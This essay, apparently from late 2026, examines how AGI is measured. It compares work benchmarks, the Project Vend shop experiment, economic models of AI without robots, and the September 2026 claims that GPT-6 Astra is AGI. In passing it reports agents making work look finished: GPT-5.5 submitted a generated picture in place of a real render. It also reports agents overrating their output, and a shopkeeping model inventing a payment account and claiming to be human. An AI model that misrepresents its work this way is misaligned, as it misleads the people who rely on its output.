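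Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% by July came from better working conditions rather than better models. The 2025 agents had a budget of at most $30 per project. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a graphics processor when it needed one, and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It had also added a second AI agent to criticise each product as a demanding client would, because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it. These changes make the test fairer to the models.

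Agents also got better at making their work look finished. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model. Instead of rendering it, the agent submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, which would have impressed a judge who opened no other file.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge had agreed with people about the overall pass rate of earlier models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly, so a company could use it to track progress, but its pass rates would mislead anyone who wanted to know how much work AI can do.

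### Why the two tests disagreed

In the autumn of 2025, the best model matched a professional on nearly half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent in another test completed one in forty freelance projects. Both teams built their tests from real paid work, and a reader could cite either result as the truth about AI and jobs.

The results don't support length as the explanation, even though the freelance projects took people about four times as long on average. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. A model can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it struggles to transcribe music that a musician can transcribe quickly. This is also a reason for caution about METR's time horizons, which assume that tasks get harder for AI as they get longer for people.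 That may be true of software but not of drawing.

Inconsistent grading doesn't explain much either. GDPval's professionals agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Suppose that each grader independently picks the better of two pieces with probability q, and ignore ties. Two graders then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 0.71 when q is about 0.82. Random mistakes of that size pull every score toward 50%. They would give a hopeless model about 18% of the wins, but they would hardly change the score of a model near the middle, so Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 46%.

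The kind of work explains much more. A typical GDPval product is a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and models were already good at making these in 2025. Agents in the Remote Labor Index had most of their few successes with similar material, such as reports and data from the web, and with images and sound. They failed at architecture, games and 3D design, where a worker has to look at the product, notice errors such as a misplaced wall, and fix them. Mazeika and colleagues had also removed from the index the writing jobs that models would have passed.

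The standards for passing also differ. A GDPval grader ranks an AI's work against a professional's, which may have faults. A Remote Labor Index judge knows which piece is the freelancer's and rejects the AI's if a client would send it back. Knowing this might bias judges against AI. Two of the researchers checked 50 random projects for acceptable work that judges had rejected and found none, so the bias is probably small.

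The two results also answer different practical questions. Mazeika and colleagues read GDPval as evidence that AI can help professionals, and their own test as a measure of whether it can replace them on a project. Patwardhan and colleagues describe a way of working in which a professional lets the model try, reviews the result and redoes the job if it isn't good enough. If a job takes a person T hours, the review takes r hours and the model succeeds with probability w, the average saving per job is

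wT − r.

For GDPval at launch, with a one-hour review, the saving is 0.476 × 7 − 1, or about 2.3 hours out of seven. That is a third of the time, even though the model failed more often than not. For the freelance projects, judges needed about 11 minutes per review, so the saving in 2025 was 0.025 × 28.9 − 0.19, or about half an hour out of nearly 29. At Fable 5.2's rate, it would be almost 12 hours. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every bad result, and the bathroom picture shows that an inexperienced reviewer might not.

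Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose tasks a third way in *GDPx*. They argue that test items should not be chosen by share of GDP or from a list of occupations, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields that can make good use of the best models. They cover eleven such fields, including chip design, biology and finance, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. Their argument is reasonable for an investor, but it moves the test further from the charter, which concerns the majority of valuable work rather than the most valuable kinds.

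Even a perfect score on any of these tests would not settle whether an AI meets the charter's condition. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a 100% automation rate might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. Their test also requires an AI only to equal a freelancer, whereas the charter requires a system to outperform people. And no test in this group measures whether a system is "highly autonomous" in the sense an employer would mean. The agents had orders not to ask questions, so they worked without help, but only until they handed over a file, and they did not have to deal with what happened afterward.

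### A month in charge of a fridge

A shopkeeper has to deal with the results of earlier decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout.

The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told the model that it owned a small business, had to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had to find suppliers, decide what to stock and answer requests. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office chat system. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

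Claudius could do many of the separate parts of the job, including supplier research, customer requests, pricing and stock, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), but the shop lost money. It invented an account on the payment service Venmo, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*. It gave discounts to practically everyone. Employees discovered that they could talk it into unusual orders, and it sold them small, heavy, expensive tungsten cubes for much less than it had paid.

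On 1 April, Claudius claimed to be a person, insisted that it could deliver products itself while wearing a blazer, and sent the office's security staff many panicked messages. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

### What a shop reveals

Few of these errors would have shown up in a test that graded one piece of work at a time. To see why the discounts would have been missed, suppose a shop buys a drink for $1.00, sells 200 a week at $1.50 and has fixed costs of $50 a week, so it makes $50 a week. If the shopkeeper gives every customer 25% off, the price falls to about $1.13, the profit on each drink falls from 50 cents to about 13, and the shop loses $25 a week. A judge who saw only one polite message granting a discount might have given it a good mark, because the mistake was in the policy and became visible only in the accounts.

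Customers also learn from a shopkeeper's mistakes, whereas a test item stays the same after a model fails it. People in an office who find that the shopkeeper is generous soon tell the others, so the pressure on Claudius grew with its own mistakes. It had no supervisor whose job was to stop it, and no natural point at which to hand over the work and move on. The false Venmo account would have been one wrong line in a written answer, but in a shop, customers could have sent money to it.

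A person running a shop would also notice the losses and change course. The two hypothetical agents in the 80-step project differed in this ability. Claudius kept notes and could see its balance, so it had the information it needed to notice the losses.

### Adding a boss

Claudius did better in the second phase, later in 2025, after Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model, changed its instructions, and gave it more tools and colleagues. These included an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, who set business goals and approved strategies, and an agent called Clothius. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and that the shop moved into profit. The agents also debated "eternal transcendence", according to the article's headline, and Seymour Cash had mixed success at enforcing discipline.

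IntuitionLabs points out that these changes happened at the same time, so the trial can't show which of them helped. Most of the improvement may have come from the better model, the extra tools, or the instructions. A company that also used two AI managers might be copying a change that made no difference. The project is best treated as a free-form experiment, which is what Anthropic called it.

### A simulated year

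Andon Labs also has a simulated version of the shop, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year. Testers can repeat the simulation and give every model the same conditions, which they can't do with the real shop. Some models now build up substantial net worth in it.

Models rank differently in the business simulation than on freelance projects. Agentpedia reports that Claude Fable 5's best final balance was $5,680, compared with $5,787 for Claude Opus 4.8. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. The gap in balances is under 2% and may well be chance, but even a tie would mean that a large gain in producing finished work brought no visible gain in running a business. The simulation may also no longer separate good models from very good ones.

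Someone has to write a simulated customer's behaviour in advance or leave it to another AI model, and the author of a simulation probably wouldn't think to include a request for tungsten cubes. A model may also take more or fewer risks in a game than it would with real money. A good result in the simulation is therefore a reason to try the model in a real shop, but it can't replace that trial.

### How much one shop can prove

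The real trials are weak measurements. They covered one shop, and each phase ran once. A second copy of Claudius running the same fridge might have lost twice as much or, with more forgiving customers, broken even. The customers worked for the company that made Claudius, and some tried to trick it, so the trial was harsher than a normal shop in some ways and more forgiving in others.

The test also had no human baseline. A small fridge in one office may be a poor business for anybody, and nobody gave a person the same starting money, customers and bankruptcy rule. An affordable comparison would be to run ten fridges in similar offices, five managed by people and five by an AI. Within a few months, that would show whether the AI was worse than people or the shop was simply a bad business, but by then the model would be out of date. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is already several generations old, and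 its failures are not evidence of how Fable 5.2 would run the same fridge.

The test also left out physical work. When Claudius ordered stock, a person had to carry it in and put it in the fridge. This is fair in a test of management, since most human managers don't unload deliveries either. But it means a profit in the second phase would not show that an AI had run the shop by itself, or what the shop would earn after paying for that labor.

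The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months* reports that Andon Labs has since moved on to a café, where AI agents hire staff, manage supplies and get through government labour inspections without a human decision-maker. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and others handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. This is the company's own description. As evidence, a single café has the same weaknesses as a single fridge.

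If the café works, it will be because an AI system without a body employs people to make the coffee and wipe the tables. The system would still be showing much of the autonomy that the charter requires.

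## How much an AI without a body could change the economy

An AI system that runs a café and hires people to make the coffee does only the desk work of the business. If AI systems did the desk work of every business, economic growth would depend on how much of today's work can be done without a body and how much a shortage of physical labor would hold back the rest of the economy. Most definitions of AGI require only desk work, so these two factors matter to anyone who hears that AGI has arrived and expects change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

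### Work that people can do from home

The best-known estimate of how much work needs no physical presence dates from the start of the Covid pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) sorted nearly 1,000 occupations using surveys from O*NET, the job database that OpenAI's researchers later used for GDPval. They ruled out an occupation if its workers' answers met any of 15 conditions, for example if most of them work outdoors every day or if handling and moving objects is very important to the job. They concluded that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. These jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of all US wages, assuming everyone works the same hours.

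Dingel and Neiman call their estimate an upper bound, because they excluded jobs that people clearly cannot do from home but kept many that would be difficult to do there. They counted 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and without teachers the 37% would fall by about six points. Teachers did work from home in 2020, but somebody else had to mind the children, and an AI teacher on a screen would have the same problem with a class of five-year-olds. The method also leaves out some work that could be done remotely, such as a nurse's notes and a building surveyor's reports, because other parts of those jobs need physical presence.

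Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* gives a newer estimate, made with AI in mind. Matthew Barnett had GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and 34% were remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. Most remote work is therefore part of jobs that also require someone to be there. An AI without a body would more often take over part of a job than all of it. For example, if AI wrote a surveyor's reports, the surveyor could inspect more buildings without retraining.

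*Comment on Barnett (2025)* notes that Barnett assumes the tasks people can do remotely are largely the ones AI can automate. This assumption is reasonable for a system that meets METR's definition of AGI, but not yet for current models. The best current model still fails most projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### If every task is necessary

The simplest model assumes that the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose building a house takes 46 hours of desk work, such as plans, permits and payroll, and 54 hours of physical work, such as bricklaying and wiring. A town with 100 hours of labour builds one house. Then AI takes over the desk work at no cost, the desk workers move to the building sites, and the town has 100 hours for physical work. It can now build

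1 / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.85 houses.

The gain comes entirely from the people who move. If none of them moved, the town would still build one house, however many plans the AI drew. If half of them moved, it would build 1.43 houses.

The figure of 1.85 is probably too high, because the 46% is a share of wages. It is right only if a lawyer who retrains as a bricklayer still produces work worth a lawyer's salary. If former desk workers instead produce as much as the average physical worker does now, the 37% share of jobs is the better figure, and the gain is 1/(1 − 0.37), or 1.59. Even that requires enough tools, materials and land for everyone. Dingel and Neiman also found that in countries with less than a third of America's income per person, the share of jobs that people can do from home may be only half as large, which would reduce the gain there to about 1.23.

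The same formula appears in *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an August 2026 essay about knowledge work. Output can rise at most fivefold if a fifth of the work has to stay human, and at most tenfold if a tenth does. The essay points out that published estimates of this fraction come from studies of how people spend their time now. The share that has to stay human could be much lower, and nobody has measured it.

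The gain in this model happens only once, whatever its exact size. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, so a rise of 85% is worth about 31 years of ordinary growth. If the gain took ten years, total growth would be about 8.5% a year, and if it took five, about 15%. One economic definition of AGI requires growth of 10%. The same AI would meet that definition for a few years if businesses adopted it quickly, but never if they adopted it slowly. In either case, growth would fall back once the last desk worker had moved.

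### How far desk work can replace physical work

The assumption of fixed proportions is too strict, because cheap desk work can replace some physical work. A video call can replace a flight, and better planning can reduce driving, but repairing a roof still takes physical work. Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when tasks must be done in fixed proportions and rises as substitution gets easier.

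Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy's income, and σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If labour is the only input and all the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, the exponent in the formula becomes 1/(1 − σ). When σ is zero, the formula gives 1/(1 − s), as in the house-building example.

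| σ | 46% automated, nobody moves | 46% automated, everyone moves | One third automated, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 2.41 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 3.43 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 6.35 | 11.76 | 3.38 |

The last column is Jones and Tonetti's own example. Workers receive about two thirds of American GDP, and the example assumes that half of that pays for cognitive work. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, AI that was infinitely productive at every cognitive task would make the country only about 19% richer. If σ is 1 or more, the gain has no limit. The size of the gain depends much more on σ than on whether the remote share is 34% or 46%.

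Jones and Tonetti support their low value of σ with evidence from computers. Computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies of how easily machines replace labour, nearly all of which estimate a σ below 1.

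Barnett thinks σ is much higher. About a third of American workers went remote in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, and he attributes much of that to people who stopped working altogether. Fitting the model to such data gave him a σ of 12.9, though he warns readers to treat the number with great caution. He also cites research on how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones, which suggests a σ of about 4. He uses 0.5, a common estimate for food and other goods, as a pessimistic lower bound. Assuming that half the displaced workers find physical work, his model shows the economy roughly doubling with σ at 0.5 and growing more than tenfold with σ at 10.

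The pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ. Most people who began working from home in 2020 kept doing the same desk work, which doesn't show whether more desk work could have made up for fewer bricklayers. Barnett acknowledges that GDP may have fallen so little because a large share of tasks could already be done remotely, though he thinks automating those tasks would then have just as large an effect. The comparison of skilled and unskilled workers has a similar weakness, because skilled workers include surgeons and nurses, and Dingel and Neiman classed only 5% of jobs in that occupational group as possible from home. They also warned, in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, that jobs that can be done from home and jobs that can't probably depend on each other in important ways.

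On this evidence, σ seems more likely to be well below 1 in the short run. It may rise over decades as businesses redesign their products to need less physical work.

### Weak links

Jones calls tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". Economists often illustrate the idea with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because of a brittle rubber seal. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises the argument and Jones's software example. Americans spend about 2% of GDP on software, so even free and unlimited software would add only about 2% to GDP if σ were 0.5, and less if σ were lower.

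Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation of physical and cognitive tasks could unfold over decades. They estimate that in American business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If AI continues that pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

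Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If people kept 5% of tasks for good, unlimited automation of the other 95% would eventually multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. In the formal model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labour remains necessary after AGI, even with unlimited computing power, if machines cannot do one essential physical task at any cost. That condition is hard to meet, since robots can already do some physical tasks, such as making some beds. If computing power is limited, human labour can also remain necessary when machines can do the task, but only at a very high cost.

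The simulations use rough measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge how far machines had taken over each of many tasks in each period. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their minimum for the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The fast case also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. The paper is still a draft, and its numbers are changing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier.

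### Cognitive AI without robots, to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI that affects only cognitive work, and assumes that robots do not advance rapidly. This is almost exactly the AI that most definitions of AGI describe. The paper comes from an institute belonging to Anthropic, which sells AI systems. It sets out three scenarios up to 2030, without estimating how likely each is, and uses a σ of 0.5.

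| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy is growing 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI. Other workers, including electricians and builders, earn 34% more because their work has become relatively scarce. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

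Most people would call this change transformative, and it happens without robots. An AGI can therefore be economically important without a body, but the lack of one has a large effect on who gains and who loses. A school-leaver who took "AGI" to mean a machine that does everything might decide against training as an electrician, even though that would be one of the better choices in this scenario.

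### Research, robots and human hands

One argument that physical work will not hold AI back for long is that if AI systems did the work of scientists and engineers, their new ideas would make everyone else more productive, including roofers. Korinek and colleagues model this effect and find that automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all three scenarios, because experiments still require physical work. They consider this a lower bound, since their model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

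Erdil and Barnett are sceptical of the emphasis on research for a different reason. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises their view that formal research and development has contributed only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they also argue that a researcher's job requires agency, several kinds of perception and the ability to stay coherent over long periods. An AI with these abilities could also do most other jobs, and that work would be worth more than research. The argument is convincing for desk jobs, but an AI would also need robots to do most jobs, because by Barnett's own count about two thirds of tasks need somebody to be physically present.

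Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots will proliferate once AI can do people's cognitive work. Binder also argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, compared with every 35 years at 2% growth.

A rough calculation shows why full automation would speed up growth so much. Jones and Tonetti's model economy has capital (machines, buildings and so on) worth two and a half years' output, and 5% of it wears out each year. Investing a fifth of output adds 8% to the capital, or 3% after wear, and the new machines are of little use without workers to run them. If robots ran the machines and also built more robots, labour would no longer limit growth. An economy that put all its output into new machines would grow by 40% a year, less 5% for wear, and double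 in a little over two years. Binder estimates a shorter doubling time, possibly because he uses data for industry, which may need less capital than the economy as a whole.

Land, energy and raw materials would still be limits, as Conversable Economist points out. Binder's figure describes an economy whose physical work is already automated, so it does not indicate how soon an AI without a body would lead to one. A capable AI could design a better robot hand, but people would have to make the hands until robots could, and a better hand would not fix the shortage of training data.

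In the meantime, AI could direct human workers. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought describe an industrial explosion that begins this way. In the next phase, autonomous machines build copies of themselves, and eventually manufacturers control matter atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

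The biggest practical difficulty in the house-building example is that a former lawyer doesn't know how to lay bricks. AI direction would help with this, since a novice with a camera and an earpiece could ask which brick comes next. If such help let every physical worker produce 50% more, the gain of 1.59 would rise to about 2.4, still without robots. It would not help much with jobs that depend on strength or on manual skill that takes practice, such as plastering.

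Estimates of the delay between cognitive and physical automation are very uncertain. Barnett wrote only that a robot able to clean a suburban home still seemed years away. The gap between the two Metaculus forecasts suggests a delay of at most about three years. The date when the delay would begin is also disputed. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expected full automation of remote work in about 20 years, but he wrote before most of the rapid progress on long software tasks.

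The length of the delay matters more than the size of the first gain. If Binder is right about annual doubling, an economy with robots would gain as much in eleven months as it had from the whole move out of desk work. If the delay were three years, it would soon matter little whether the AGI test had included physical tasks. But an apprentice electrician starting today could spend half a career in a twenty-year delay, with AI doing nearly all the desk work and people still doing the wiring.

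### Large effects before any AGI

AI can also cause upheaval without meeting any definition of AGI. By the software calculation, fully automating software might add no more to GDP than an ordinary year's growth. Most programmers could still lose their present jobs. An AI that could only write software would fail any broad set of AGI tests, with or without physical tasks, so a government that waited for an AGI announcement before helping programmers would act too late.

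Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can do great harm. For example, somebody could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The model that makes the benefits small also makes the damage large. Take a service, such as electronic payments, that accounts for 2% of the economy, and set σ at 0.3. If AI made the service infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 0.9%. If an attack cut the service by 90%, GDP would fall to

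(0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1^(−7/3))^(−3/7) ≈ 0.49

of its former level, a loss of about half for as long as the attack lasted. In reality people would find ways round the problem, such as cash and paper records, so the loss would probably be smaller. But the attacker would need no robot. Adding a kitchen test to the definition of AGI would give a better idea of which jobs machines can do, but a government that used the definition as a warning of such attacks would get the warning later.

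### Jobs and growth so far

By September 2026, AI had not visibly changed the American economy as a whole. Korinek and colleagues describe its effects on the labour market as relatively muted despite rapid growth in its use, and the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. They say this could mean that the effects will stay small, or that this is the very beginning of a much larger change. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* advises scepticism about any early finding, because earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data.

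If the weak-links argument is right, even very capable AI would add little to GDP at first, so the muted growth figures aren't good evidence that the AI is weak. They also don't test the model of an economy with free desk work, because current systems can't yet do all desk work.

Forecasters expect a moderate effect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected growth of 2.5% a year, about half a point above the usual medium-term forecasts. The experts predicted growth of only about 4% even when asked to suppose that AI would surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Barnett's preferred scenario, in which AI does only the remote work, implies growth of more than 25% a year if the change takes a decade. Most of that gap comes from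 different beliefs about σ and the speed of adoption, which no AGI test measures.

The difference in pay between desk workers and everyone else may be a better early sign of AI's effect on the economy than GDP. In all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, wages for cognitive work grow more slowly than they would have without AI, while other wages grow faster. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so it's too early to tell from pay in late 2026 which is closest.

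## The September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived

In September 2026, two executives said that AGI had arrived, though AI had hardly shown up in American economic data. Both meant GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, at first to a limited group of organisations. Neither defined AGI, so anyone checking the claim has to choose a definition.

### What the executives said

Two days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in Sources' podcast interview *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age. He also said AGI was "sort of" here, or close, and that declaring it would have no significance.

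Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left it to readers to decide, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack that Siegler quotes.

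Brockman was vaguer about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise, but it had not happened like that.

His main reason for optimism was Astra's skill at operating a computer. Until recently, developers had to write a connector for each program they wanted an AI system to use, and many programs can't have one. A model that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program a person can. This is a good argument that Astra can attempt more kinds of desk work than earlier models. It has no bearing on physical work, and it doesn't show how long Astra can work unsupervised.

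On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia processors used to train Astra and said that 400,000 more would soon come online. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

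Huang had already declared AGI in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology business and make it worth $1 billion. Fortune reports that he answered "I think it's now" and then pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. TechSpot reports that on an earnings call in late August he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Within six months he had declared AGI by two different standards and then, in September, without giving one.

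Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as writing that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Huang did have an incentive, since Nvidia makes the processors, which is a reason to check his claim but not evidence that it is wrong. Marcus did not dismiss the model itself, and his first reaction was that Astra looked "pretty impressive", as quoted by gleem in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

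### Astra's results

Neither executive named a test that would settle the matter, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's results on dozens of them.

| Test | What it involves | Astra | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games without instructions | 99.9% | 30.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 70.2% |
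| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions from many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% | 31.4% |

The highest scores are for games and mathematics, and the lowest is for office work. OpenAI's list compares Astra only with other AI models, so we can't tell from these scores whether it is superhuman at puzzles or poor at clerical jobs. An experienced office worker might score 95% on AutomationBench or 35%. The OSWorld result includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra completed 73 of every 100 tasks.

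The list does show rapid progress. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, less than half Astra's result. But Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam and, by 65.7 points to 61.2, on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Apart from ARC-AGI-3, the case for calling Claude AGI is nearly as strong as the case for Astra.

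No test on OpenAI's list requires a body. Astra can lay out a circuit board and animate a car's transmission in design software, but someone else has to build the physical parts. There is also little evidence about long projects. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs roughly 40 minutes for an OSWorld task. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can now keep notes and search earlier parts of a session when there is too much material to read at once. This should help with a six-week accounting project, but OpenAI gives no score for work of that length.

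### One game, two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 result is the most impressive on the list and has the clearest human comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as an abstract game on a grid, in which the player has to find out, by trying moves, what the pieces do and what counts as winning. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play it and recorded how many moves they took to finish each level. With OpenAI's adapted set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, so it is probably a harder standard than a typical player's performance.

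Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% on the adapted one. The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses software to condense the conversation when it gets long.

ARC Prize ran both versions at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard set-up, and at least 96.7% at every level with the adapted one. This suggests that Astra had little trouble working out the games and more trouble deciding what to write down.

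A person playing a game remembers earlier moves without taking notes, so the adapted set-up is arguably the fairer comparison with people. But the standard score is probably a better indicator of how a model would handle long tasks. Someone replacing an accounting system produces far more material in six weeks than a model can hold in context, and has to know which of the first week's decisions to record. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

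OpenAI released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It scored 100% on the adapted set-up and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The adapted set-up can therefore no longer measure progress.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can", as efficiently as a human can. Those skills include plastering a ceiling and calming a frightened child, so a perfect score on the games would meet only a small part of the definition.

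### Older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, because there is no generally accepted test for AGI. The collection is much broader than OpenAI's list and includes Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, the robot student, Nilsson's employment test, Atari games, driving, robot control, and the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage.

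The table cites evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra, for Turing's game and for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain from its design. This is reasonable for conversation, since a newer model is unlikely to be much worse at it, but it would be risky for anything that depends on the particular model, such as how reliably it works alone. The AGI Society says that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. OpenAI's launch results contain no physical task, so they would not help with coffee-making or robot control.

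The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, which Astra then put into a form that a computer could check. Independent experts had not yet examined it when the AGI Society wrote. If the proof holds up, it will be strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but people who argue that Astra itself is AGI can cite only its work on the computer-checkable version.

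### Four definitions applied to Astra

In their 2023 grid, Morris and colleagues class a system as Competent AGI if it matches the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. Astra surely meets that standard in mathematics, and METR found in November that leading public models usually match or beat skilled people at coding. For most other desk work, nobody has published results comparing Astra with skilled people on the same tasks.

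Under the grid, a tester can also deny the grade by naming a few things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He gave no example. If physical tasks counted, clearing a table would be enough. Since they don't, a tester might try a long, ordinary task such as organising a wedding, but that takes months, and Huang made his claim three days after the launch.

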